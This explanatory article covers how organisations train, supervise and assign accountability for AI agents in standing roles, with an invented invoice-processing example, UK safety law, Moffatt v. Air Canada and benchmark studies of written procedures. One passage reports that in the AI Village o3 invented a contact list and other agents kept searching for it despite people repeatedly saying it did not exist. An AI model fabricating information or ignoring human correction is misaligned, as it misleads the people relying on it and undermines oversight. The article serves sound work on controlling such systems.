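# Training and supervision of AI workers in organisations, with risk controls and emergency procedures

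## What an AI worker is, and what employers already owe human workers

An AI worker is an artificial intelligence system that has a continuing role in an organisation and can act on the organisation's systems. It might enter supplier invoices in the accounts, answer customers' questions, or write and change programs. The term describes how an organisation uses the system and gives it no legal status.

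A company that puts an AI system into such a post faces problems it already knows from hiring people. Someone has to prepare the system for the work, decide when it is fit to start, work out what could go wrong and how to stop it, and then monitor what it does. For human staff, employers settle these matters under law and practice developed over decades, much of it concerned with safety at work.

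### How an agent works

Most systems that companies now place in such roles are agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them plan, use tools, observe the result and continue. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text in reply, so it needs this other software to read or change records in an accounts system.

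*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. The harness keeps the work going by turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcome of each action back to the model as new input. It can also contain approval points, where an action waits until a person allows it. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, and may add a memory that keeps information from earlier work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists much the same parts. It adds two that matter in an office: triggers (the conditions on which the agent starts to act) and privileges (its permissions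 to use other systems).

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to process its supplier invoices. Ten copies run at once, each a separate instance of the same model with the same instructions. Together they handle 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day. One employee, the supervisor, follows their daily work and can correct or stop them. The supervisor needs four minutes to check an invoice.

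An invoice arrives by email and triggers one of the copies. The model produces a short plan to find the purchase order, compare it with the invoice, and enter the invoice for payment. The harness turns the first step into a search of the purchasing system and returns the order to the model. The quantities match, but the copy then looks up the delivery record, which shows fewer boxes than the supplier billed for. The model produces a new plan, and the copy writes to the supplier to ask about the missing boxes. It saves a note in its memory so that it can resume the work where it stopped when the supplier replies.

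The cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the task is finished or something halts it. When Reid and colleagues describe an agent as planning, they mean that it produces output which people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They do not claim that anything like human thought produces it.

Each copy handles 200 invoices a day, an average of one every 2.4 minutes. The supervisor therefore takes longer to check an invoice than the agent takes to handle it.

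### Chatbots, scripts and AI workers

A chatbot can run on the same language model as the invoice agent, but a person decides what to do with the chatbot's output. If a clerk pastes an invoice into a chatbot and asks whether the total is right, a wrong answer can enter the accounts only if the clerk acts on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly distinguishes generative AI, which makes text, images and other content for people to use, from agentic systems, which connect the same technology to other software and take actions themselves.

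Like an agent, a fixed automation script acts on other systems, and companies have used scripts for far longer than agents. A programmer writes the script's steps beforehand. For example, it approves an invoice that matches the purchase order and the delivery record, and puts any other invoice in a queue for a clerk. Anyone who can read the script can tell what it will do. It would have put the short delivery in the queue, because no rule covered writing to the supplier. An agent can handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

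The boundary between agents and other software is not always clear. Many companies use a language model within a fixed sequence, where it extracts the date and amount from an invoice, for example, and ordinary software does the rest. Reid and colleagues do not count this as an agent, because the model cannot observe the result and adjust what it does next. They acknowledge that some rule-based automation also has a feedback loop, but they consider agents built on language models different because they are general. The same model can handle invoices, complaints and program code.

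An agent is an AI worker only if it has a standing job, keeps its permissions from one day to the next, and does work that other people come to depend on. The invoice agent fits this description, but an agent that an employee starts once to sort an old folder of files is just a tool. Because an AI worker's job is ongoing, it needs to be reliable as well as capable. Reid and colleagues define capability as the ability to succeed under given conditions, and reliability as the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. They note that language models sometimes fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, respond differently to small changes in wording and misstate their own confidence. A person may catch such an error in a one-off task, but a copy of the agent that handles 200 invoices a day has 200 chances a day to make one.

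An agent may be the wrong choice for many repetitive jobs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions, including dropping a low-value process, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A job that ends in payments to suppliers does not fit that advice well. If most invoices match their orders exactly, the invented company could process those with a script and use the agent only for the rest, so that the agent, the least predictable part of the system, makes fewer decisions.

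### How many organisations use them

The best-known figures come from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said that their organisation was scaling AI agents (the stage after experiments and pilots), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share among respondents from smaller organisations was essentially flat, at 22 per cent. The survey defined agents as systems, built on general-purpose AI models, that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. That is close to the meaning of "agent" here, though a system could meet the survey's definition without holding a continuing role.

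The 40 per cent figure covers large companies that have taken agents past the pilot stage in at least one business function. It is a poor measure of how much of the work agents do. Across firms of all sizes, only about 12 per cent of respondents reported scaling agents even in the function where they were most common. Scaling was highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The answers are also self-reported. They come from an online questionnaire completed in May and June 2026 by 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than 650 of them in top executive posts, and the firm that ran it sells advice on AI. These limits do not rule out a real rise from 27 to 40 per cent.

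Official figures for the United Kingdom are lower. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that around 35 per cent of businesses with 10 or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from around 12 per cent in September 2023. Of the businesses using AI, only 10 per cent described their use as extensive. The ONS list of technologies includes large language models, image processing and robotics but has no separate category for agents, so the figures do not show how many British firms have AI workers. ONS explains that surveys disagree widely because asking senior executives about any use anywhere in the firm produces much higher figures, 71 per cent of UK firms in one case. McKinsey asks a similarly broad question.

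Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found two common patterns in mid-2026. Inside the organisation, agents write code, carry out research for staff and arrange schedules, mostly where a person or a program can check the output. Companies tightly limit what agents do when their work involves people outside the organisation. These agents turn submitted documents into structured information, or answer customers according to a handbook of standard procedures and decline when they find no relevant source. The companies accept a less flexible system in exchange for more control over it. The invoice agent does more than most of these document systems, because it also acts on what it has read.

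### What the law requires for human workers

British law provides one example of what employers owe the people who work for them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* as the primary legislation on occupational health and safety in Great Britain. Section 2 of the revised text, which legislation.gov.uk gives as up to date to 10 July 2026, begins with a general duty on every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The employer must therefore do what is reasonably practicable, but need not guarantee that nobody will come to harm.

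Section 2 then lists what the general duty includes. Employers must provide "such information, instruction, training and supervision as is necessary" to meet it. For example, a new warehouse worker needs to know that forklifts use the aisle (information) and to be told where to walk (instruction). Learning to drive a forklift takes practice under guidance (training), and someone should watch the driver while the skill is new (supervision). The same list requires safe equipment and safe systems of work, so an employer who provides a dangerous machine cannot meet the duty just by training people to be careful with it.

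Section 3 of the 1974 Act also requires employers to run their business in a way that does not expose non-employees, such as customers and passers-by, to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 7 requires employees to take reasonable care of their own safety and that of others their work may affect, and to co-operate with their employer on safety.

The *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* turn these general duties into a routine. Regulation 3 requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to employees and to other people affected by the business. The employer must review the assessment when there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or when the matters it covers have changed significantly. An employer with five or more employees must also record the significant findings. The employer then chooses precautions according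 to set principles of prevention, which are closely related to the ranking known as the hierarchy of controls. Regulation 5 requires arrangements for planning, organising, controlling, monitoring and reviewing those precautions.

Regulation 13 covers training. Before giving someone a task, the employer must take into account that person's capabilities in relation to health and safety. The employer must provide training when a person joins, and again when a change of duties, equipment, technology or working method brings new or increased risks. The employer must also repeat the training periodically where appropriate and adapt it as the risks change.

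Regulation 8 requires employers to set up procedures for "serious and imminent danger" and to name enough competent people to carry out an evacuation. As far as practicable, the procedures must ensure that people in danger learn what the hazard is and what others are doing to protect them. People must be able to stop work and go at once to a place of safety, using their own judgement if there is nobody to guide them. Except in special cases that the procedures specify, nobody may resume work while the danger lasts. Regulation 9 requires employers to arrange any necessary contacts with outside services, particularly for first aid, emergency medical care and rescue. Regulation 14 requires employees to report serious and immediate dangers, and any shortcomings in the employer's precautions.

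### Whom the duties protect

This law covers harm that employees' work may do to others or to the employees themselves, and much of the detail concerns harm to employees. The 1999 regulations require safety training to take place during working hours. The 1974 Act forbids employers to charge employees for anything that safety law specifically requires. Employees also have the right to stop work and leave so that they can save themselves.

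Employers train and supervise human workers partly to protect the workers themselves. Training and supervising an AI worker protects only the organisation and the people affected by the work. Training here means anything that fits the AI system for its role, from adjusting the numerical weights inside the model to writing its instructions. Supervision means following its work and correcting or stopping it. Emergency plans also serve a different purpose, since a human worker leaves a burning building to escape harm, whereas a company halts an invoice agent to end the harm the agent is doing.

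These laws also do not oblige a company to train an AI system as they oblige it to train an employee. They cover health and safety, and paying an invoice twice does not injure anyone. The invented company can therefore use them as a model, but its duty to get payments right comes from elsewhere. The laws would apply directly if an AI worker scheduled lift maintenance, because the employer's duties under section 3 and regulation 3 cover how it conducts its business, and their wording makes no exception for tasks handed to software.

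The people who work with an AI worker, including its supervisor, keep every protection they had. If its arrival exposes them to new or increased risks, the employer must train them under regulation 13, and if the work changes significantly, the employer must review the risk assessment. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 47 per cent of middle managers and individual contributors reported at least one strain from using AI at work, such as stress, mental fatigue or being overwhelmed by the volume of output, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers. Those answers concern AI tools in general, and the evidence on overseeing agents specifically is mostly anecdotal so far. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive, said in an interview for an Irish Times piece that he has learnt to run no more than two or three agents at once, while the supervisor in our invented example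 has ten.

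## Can an AI system be managed like an employee, and who answers for it?

Managers already have ways of getting acceptable work from people who make mistakes, and some writers on business want companies to manage AI workers in the same way. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. Agents do the work of a role, under authority that someone has delegated to them.
2. Management practices exist to limit the harm that imperfect workers can do.
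3. Those practices work on agents too.

The first premise is almost true by definition for AI workers. The second leaves out the protection of the workers themselves, but the argument requires only that limiting harm be one purpose of the practices. The third premise is an empirical claim that is true of only some practices.

### Fuller's proposal

Fuller (2026) argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, a Harvard Business Review opinion article, that companies miss much of AI's value because they have not reorganised work around it. He recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees. Each agent would have a job description that sets out its responsibilities and the decisions it may take. According to a trade-press summary, PYMNTS's *The Enterprise's New Hire Is an AI Agent*, the description would also specify the limits of the agent's authority and when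 it must ask a person. A human supervisor would oversee each agent, and managers would regularly review its work against explicit measures of accuracy, reliability and timeliness. The agent would start out like an intern and have to prove itself before full deployment. Fuller also advises companies to name their agents so that staff can talk about what each one does.

The invoice agent's job description might allow it to enter any invoice that matches its purchase order and delivery record, and to write to suppliers about discrepancies. The agent would have to ask a person before accepting a new supplier.

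Most of these recommendations are instructions to people. The company has to decide what the agent may do in order to write its job description, and appointing a supervisor gives someone a duty. Both steps would make sense even if the agent were nothing like an employee. Starting the agent as a kind of intern and giving it a name depend more on the analogy. These steps rest on the assumptions that an agent can earn trust roughly as a newcomer does and that people will keep checking the work of something they think of as a colleague.

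### Practices that carry over

Companies have always employed some people who make mistakes and a few who cheat, so many of their safeguards do not depend on a worker's goodwill. Reid and colleagues say that organisations can extend several of these to AI agents without reinventing them. They can give each role only the permissions it needs, separate duties so that nobody both starts and approves a consequential action, keep audit trails, and investigate suppliers and counterparties before dealing with them. For example, if the accounts system does not let an invoice agent or a clerk change a supplier's bank details, a fraudulent email cannot trick either of them into changing those details there.

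Separation of duties needs adjusting for AI workers because it assumes two parties who are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one copy of the invoice agent enters a payment and another approves it, the same model performs both steps, with the same blind spots. Using a different model to approve payments helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A person, or a fixed rule in ordinary software, is a more independent approver.

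Audit trails need more detail for AI agents than for human staff. A clerk's name beside an entry shows whom to ask about it, but if ten copies of an agent share one login, the record doesn't show which copy made the entry. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each copy its own identifier, linked to a named person who answers for it. They also advise against letting agents run on an employee's credentials.

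Asking an AI worker what happened is also less useful than asking a clerk, because the reasoning a language model writes out does not always match how it reached its result. Reid and colleagues still count that reasoning among the best evidence available, so an investigator should read it but check it against the record of what the copy did.

### Practices that depend on the worker's motives

Other practices depend on what the worker wants. A clerk who fears losing a salary, or looking foolish in front of colleagues, has a reason to check an invoice twice. An agent has no salary or career, and Reid and colleagues conclude that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to it. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* that people who work together can hold each other to account partly because they care about their reputation, respond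 to social pressure and feel shame, and that an agent does none of these things.

Their study followed an agent that a large technology company placed in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams over five months. It filed software bugs, scheduled meetings and summarised discussions, often without anyone asking. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each, deliberately choosing people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. All the authors work at Google and some of them built the agent, but the researchers who ran the interviews did not help design it and kept the raw data from its developers. A sample like this can reveal kinds of problems that managers might not have expected, but not how common they are.

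Several interviewees wanted what Fuller recommends, which is for an agent to earn its independence as a junior employee does, by doing easy tasks well. One team gave it only low-stakes work inside its own chat. But the comparison also misled people, because a manager can usually assume that a new colleague who is excellent at a hard task is competent at easier ones. One participant said the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, to a degree that is rare in people. It could be great at debugging and still get every social norm wrong. In one team it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. A good record at matching invoices is therefore weak evidence that the invoice agent will write sensible emails to suppliers, and a trial period has to test each task separately.

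Giving the agent feedback was also difficult. One participant said she had told it to respond less often. It agreed, but she could not tell whether the instruction had been stored in its memory, or where. A clerk may also ignore a manager's correction, but will normally remember the conversation. With an agent, someone has to change the stored instructions and then test whether its behaviour has changed.

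Liability can still encourage some care, provided it falls on someone able to take precautions. The threat of a lawsuit does not affect how the invoice agent behaves, but the company that runs it and the firm that sold it both have money to lose and can change how it works.

### Speed, copying and short-lived identities

Reid and colleagues identify further assumptions that fail when an agent replaces a person, even if nobody is relying on its motives. One is that mistakes arrive slowly enough for people to discuss them as they come up. In an accounts office, a clerk who notices something odd tells the supervisor, who looks into it and decides what to do. But in the four minutes the supervisor takes to check one invoice, the ten copies of the agent handle about 17 more invoices.

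When AI workers are copies of one system, a single error can affect all their work. Suppose one of ten clerks misunderstands the rule on early-payment discounts. The mistake affects that clerk's share of the work, and a colleague may well notice it. If the misunderstanding lies in instructions shared by all ten copies, it can affect any of the 2,000 invoices that arrive that day, and the copies are unlikely to notice because they all apply the rule in the same way. Reid and colleagues say that identical flaws repeated across a population have no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees. That seems slightly too strong, since a bad training manual can mislead a whole department, although people read a manual differently and some complain about it.

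Agents also lack stable identities. A copy may exist for only one task, so it builds up no record of service. The model version, instructions, permissions and any stored memory do persist, and a company's performance records are useful only if they refer to those.

### What dismissing the invoice agent would mean

Dismissal deters, and it also removes the person who was doing the damage. Removal might seem to work on an agent even where deterrence fails. Suppose a copy of the invoice agent pays a supplier twice because the supplier sent the same bill again under a new number. The agent's owner (the named person who answers for its deployment, permissions and results) wants to get rid of whatever was responsible.

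Deleting that one copy will help only if the fault was unique to it. For example, the copy might have saved a mistaken note in its memory that this supplier always sends separate bills for separate deliveries. Deleting the note along with the copy would remove the cause. But if the model tends to overlook duplicate bills with different numbers, or the instructions never mention them, the other nine copies would have made the same payment.

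The owner could stop all ten and start ten new ones. If the replacements run on the same model with the same instructions, the company has in effect rehired the clerk it dismissed. It would do better to keep the agent and add a rule in the payment software that blocks a second payment against the same purchase order. A good manager responds to an honest mistake in a similar way, by changing the procedure.

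Changing the model is the closest equivalent to hiring someone else. A model from another developer will have different weaknesses, though, judging by the 60 per cent figure, it will probably share some of the old ones. The change also makes much of what the company has learned about the agent's reliability out of date. This affects all ten copies at once, whereas a department that replaces one of its ten clerks still has nine experienced people.

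Reid and colleagues describe a real case that resembles a dismissal. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the project AI Digest, agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there was none. The operators eventually banned o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

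Reid and colleagues say the ban was a genuine remedy but came after the damage and covered only the operators' own platform. The case also suggests that removing an agent may not be enough. The file was separate from o3, and the other agents would have gone on believing in it even if o3 had left on the first day. When a company withdraws an AI worker, someone has to go through the notes, files and half-finished tasks it leaves behind.

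Dismissing an AI worker can only mean changing some part of the arrangement: the copy, its memory, the instructions, the model or the job itself. The owner cannot sensibly choose which part to change without first finding out where the fault was. An employer can dismiss a human employee without that inquiry and still be rid of the problem.

### What calling it an employee does to the staff

Some experimental evidence bears on Fuller's advice to name agents. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23 per cent said their organisation already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The researchers then gave managers the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. They told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an AI employee had, and the rest that a human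 employee had, so any difference in the reviewing came from the label. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, published by MIT, the managers had 20 minutes, and the human employee was named Alex and the AI employee Alex-3.

Across the full sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart. In that group, managers who thought an AI employee had done the work caught fewer errors than those who thought it came from a tool, a drop of 7 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. Their requests for additional review were 22 points higher. They also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

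This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Krass reports 813 reliable responses. If 23 per cent of those came from organisations with agents on the chart, the group that showed the effect contained about 190 people, spread over three labels. Such organisations also differ from others in size, industry and enthusiasm for AI, so something other than the chart may have made their managers respond to the label. The figures come from a draft of March 2026, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* refers to a newer version from July. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) and reports an 18 per cent fall in errors caught, but it does not mention the subgroup, which makes the result look more general than the draft supports.

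Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) argue in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* that companies should respond by taking the language of teammates more seriously, with clear standards and a human owner for every outcome. They quote an executive at BNY, a bank with what it calls digital employees, who says that accountability always remains with people. That may be right as policy, but the managers in the experiment were responsible for signing off the documents under every label, and some still checked less when the label was "AI employee". Until there is better evidence, a plain functional name such as "invoice agent" seems safer. It still lets staff say which system they mean, which was Fuller's reason for having names.

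### Owner, supervisor, supplier and developer

Reid and colleagues say that an identifiable person should answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the safeguards around it. But BSI, the British standards body, reports limited evidence so far that organisations consistently have clear owners of AI.

At least four parties can influence what the invoice agent does, and each controls something different. They include the supplier, which sells or configures the agent, and the model developer, which trained the language model inside it. One company may be both.

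| Party | What it controls | A fault it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The agent's job, permissions and workload, and the time available for supervision | Letting the agent make payments with no check for duplicates |
| Supervisor | Daily corrections and the decision to stop the agent | Seeing repeated double payments and letting the agent continue |
| Supplier | The software around the model, and updates to it | Releasing an update that breaks the link to delivery records |
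| Model developer | The model's training and the information published about its limits | Concealing a known tendency to misread amounts |

In this table, whoever could have prevented a fault, and had the job of doing so, should answer for it. But real failures often have several causes. The supplier's update might drop a warning, the owner might raise the payment limit in the same week, and the supervisor might be on leave when the first duplicate payment goes through. Each of these could be reasonable by itself. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that some harms have no single decisive step, and they recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards. For the invoice agent, the owner would answer for every payment, including those that went wrong through somebody else's mistake. The owner could then try to recover the loss from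 the supplier, as far as the contract allows.

An owner in this sense is accountable inside the company. The supplier who was not paid, or the customer who received a wrong answer, will normally pursue the company rather than the owner.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada once tried to avoid that result. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the airline's page on bereavement travel, the policy did not cover requests made after the journey. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words.

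In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there.

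Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in giving it, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

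Lawyers have been careful not to overstate the importance of the Moffatt decision. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, but calls the case a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on the terms of its tariff without producing them and offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

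Rivers held Air Canada responsible because the chatbot was part of the company's equipment. He did not treat it as a member of staff, so the customer's claim needed no analogy with employment. Negligence also depends on whether the company took reasonable care. A firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected known errors would have had a better defence than Air Canada did, despite Rivers's broad remark about responsibility for everything on the website.

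The case concerned information, but an agent also takes actions. If the invoice agent promised a supplier early payment, a court might have to decide whether the promise bound the company. Rivers did not need to consider that question of contract law. The separate-entity argument seems unlikely to succeed there either, because the company chose the agent, gave it an email account and told it to write to suppliers.

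### The moral crumple zone

Once the company has paid for a mistake, it may look for someone inside to blame, and the nearest person is the supervisor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator may absorb the blame for an automated system's mistake despite having had little control over what happened, while the people who designed and chose the system escape it. The phrase refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

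Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found workers in a similar position when they interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Radiologists and other doctors received suggestions from software but made the final decision themselves, so it made sense for them to answer for it. Bank staff, however, had to explain loan approvals and refusals to customers although automated systems had made those decisions. Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for cases where a worker remains accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved, partly or wholly, to an AI system. Sixteen interviews cannot show how widespread the problem is, and many of the systems were simpler than agents. But an agent can create the same asymmetry whenever its supervisor has to sign for work that someone else has allowed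 it to do.

Some managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues assigned less responsibility to themselves, which seems to be the opposite reaction. The two findings are compatible because the experiment measured how much responsibility people accept, whereas a crumple zone depends on how much others impose on them. A supervisor may believe that the agent made the mistake while the company holds the supervisor accountable. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between perceived and enforceable responsibility an accountability wedge. People may also react differently when the alternative is a human colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment based on the hypothesis that employees blame themselves more for a bad loan decision when their teammate is an AI system than when it is a person.

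It is fair to blame a supervisor only if they had a real chance to prevent the harm, which requires authority. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the power to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw tool access, reverse actions that are not yet final and return the work to people. Someone who can only click "approve" does not have that power. Supervisors must also be free to use their authority, so one who halts the invoice agent in good faith should not be punished if the alarm was false and some suppliers were paid late.

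The supervisor also needs information and time. A supervisor who spends four minutes on each invoice and does nothing else for eight hours can check only 120 of the day's 2,000. If a bad payment goes through among the other 1,880 and nothing had flagged it, it would be absurd to blame the supervisor for missing it. The owner should answer for that payment, having set the workload and decided how much checking the company would pay for. The supervisor can fairly be held responsible for checking one of the 120 carelessly, or for ignoring a clear warning when there was time to act on it.

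## What training an AI worker involves

Unlike a clerk's training, which is held in the clerk's own memory, an AI worker's training is spread across the model's weights, the instructions around it, the documents it can search and any notes it keeps. Different people control these, so the invoice agent's owner cannot change all of them.

### Five layers of training

The model developer does most of the training by adjusting the model's numerical weights, first using very large amounts of text and then examples of good and bad responses. A company that buys access to the model cannot alter this training, though it can switch to another model.

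Fine-tuning continues the process on an organisation's own data. The invented company could fine-tune a model on several years of invoices and the entries its clerks made for them, and the model would pick up the clerks' habits, including the bad ones. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out that every update to the weights requires computing equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it acquires new ones. Nobody can open the weights and delete a single lesson. *From Storage to Experience*, a 2026 survey of agent memory, notes that people can read and edit experience that an agent keeps as text, whereas fine-tuning turns it into model parameters.

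The harness puts standing instructions and written procedures into the model's input as text. The agent may also search a collection of documents, such as supplier contracts, and read what it finds. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent with a memory can write notes about its own work and read them later.

| Layer | Who controls it | How long the effect lasts | Main cost | How to undo it |
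|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's training | The model developer | Until the model version changes | Included in the price of the model | Switch to another model or version |
| Fine-tuning | The company, or a supplier working for it | Until the company replaces the fine-tuned model | Preparing examples, computing and retesting | Return to the earlier weights and lose everything from that round |
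| Instructions and procedures | The owner | As long as the text stays in the agent's input | Staff time, and a charge for processing the text on each task | Restore the previous version |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever maintains the documents | One task at a time | Keeping the documents accurate | Correct or remove the document |
| Memory | The agent writes it, under rules the owner sets | Until someone deletes it or the agent rewrites it | Staff time to check the notes | Delete the note and any lessons that came from it |

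The purchasing department may accidentally retrain the invoice agent by editing a contract summary without knowing that the agent reads it. Undoing a change to an agent's instructions also does not reverse what the agent did under them, such as making payments.

### Experiments on written procedures

Most companies will train their AI workers through text, because it is cheap and easy to change. The evidence on how well this works is mixed.

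*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. A "skill" here is a folder of written procedures, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent opens when a task calls for it. The study tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each combination tried every task three times without skills and three times with skills prepared by people, and a program checked the results. The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent with skills. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

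In finance and economics, the field closest to the invoice agent's work, the pass rate rose from 19.1 to 33.3 per cent over nine tasks, but the agents still failed two attempts in three.

Short procedures helped more than long ones. Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added only 0.7, though some of this difference may be because difficult tasks tend to have longer documentation. In the three set-ups that Li and colleagues tested, agents that wrote their own skills had pass rates 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found what it had written, or the text was confidently wrong.

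An ordinary office will probably gain less than the average of 16.6 points. While building the benchmark, the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Each remaining task also came with suitable skills, whereas a working agent has to choose from whatever its company has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to test agents that have to make this choice, with and without memory, but so far presents only a design. The *SkillsBench* task set has also changed over time, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

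Studies of coding agents are much less encouraging. Programmers often put a "context file", usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a software project to tell agents how the project works. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Compared with having no file, files generated by a language model lowered success rates by 0.5 and 2 per cent on the two sets, and files written by the projects' developers raised them by 2.4 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 20 and 23 per cent.

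*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code passed 53.3 per cent of its runs without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one, while Codex went from 58.8 to 56.9 per cent. The experiment had only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. More usefully, it found that the near misses were usually due to poor engineering, such as choosing the wrong design, which no fact in the file would have prevented.

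Skills helped much more than context files partly because of the tasks selected for *SkillsBench*, and probably also because of what the text contained. A context file often describes a project that the agent can inspect for itself, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that such overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. A skill explains how to do a specialised job that the model may not know how to do. The benefit of skills was smaller in software engineering, at 11.6 points, than in natural science, at 28.8.

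Khatri suggests another reason why such studies disagree. Extra text can change the result only on borderline tasks, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six were borderline for exactly one of them.

Written procedures help the invoice agent more than they help a coding agent that can read the code. No model can work out from general knowledge that this company pays carriage charges only when they appear on the purchase order. The owner should write down rules like this, leave out general accounting advice, and run the same cases with and without the new text to see whether it changes the results.

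### A training programme for the invoice agent

The programme would begin with the job description that Fuller recommends, with the forbidden actions spelled out. The agent must not change a supplier's bank details, promise early payment or split an invoice to get it under an approval limit. Each prohibition should come with an alternative action. For example, if a supplier asks for payment into a new account, the agent should hold the invoice and send the request to the supervisor.

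The next step is to write the procedures, which is harder than it looks. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that everyday practice in organisations rests less on formal regulations than on conventions that develop gradually. For example, an experienced clerk knows that initials on a delivery note mean the warehouse accepted a substitute product, or that "urgent" on one supplier's invoices means nothing. Nobody wrote these things down because everyone in the office already knew them. The procedure should therefore replace instructions like "check anything unusual" with specific amounts, dates and named records, and someone from outside the accounts department should test it by trying to follow it.

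The agent must also be able to see the facts that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes agents taking actions that look proper but break company policy, because the information available to them lacked the facts that would have revealed the problem. For example, an invoice agent cannot follow a rule against paying suppliers in a legal dispute if the list of disputes is in a system it cannot read.

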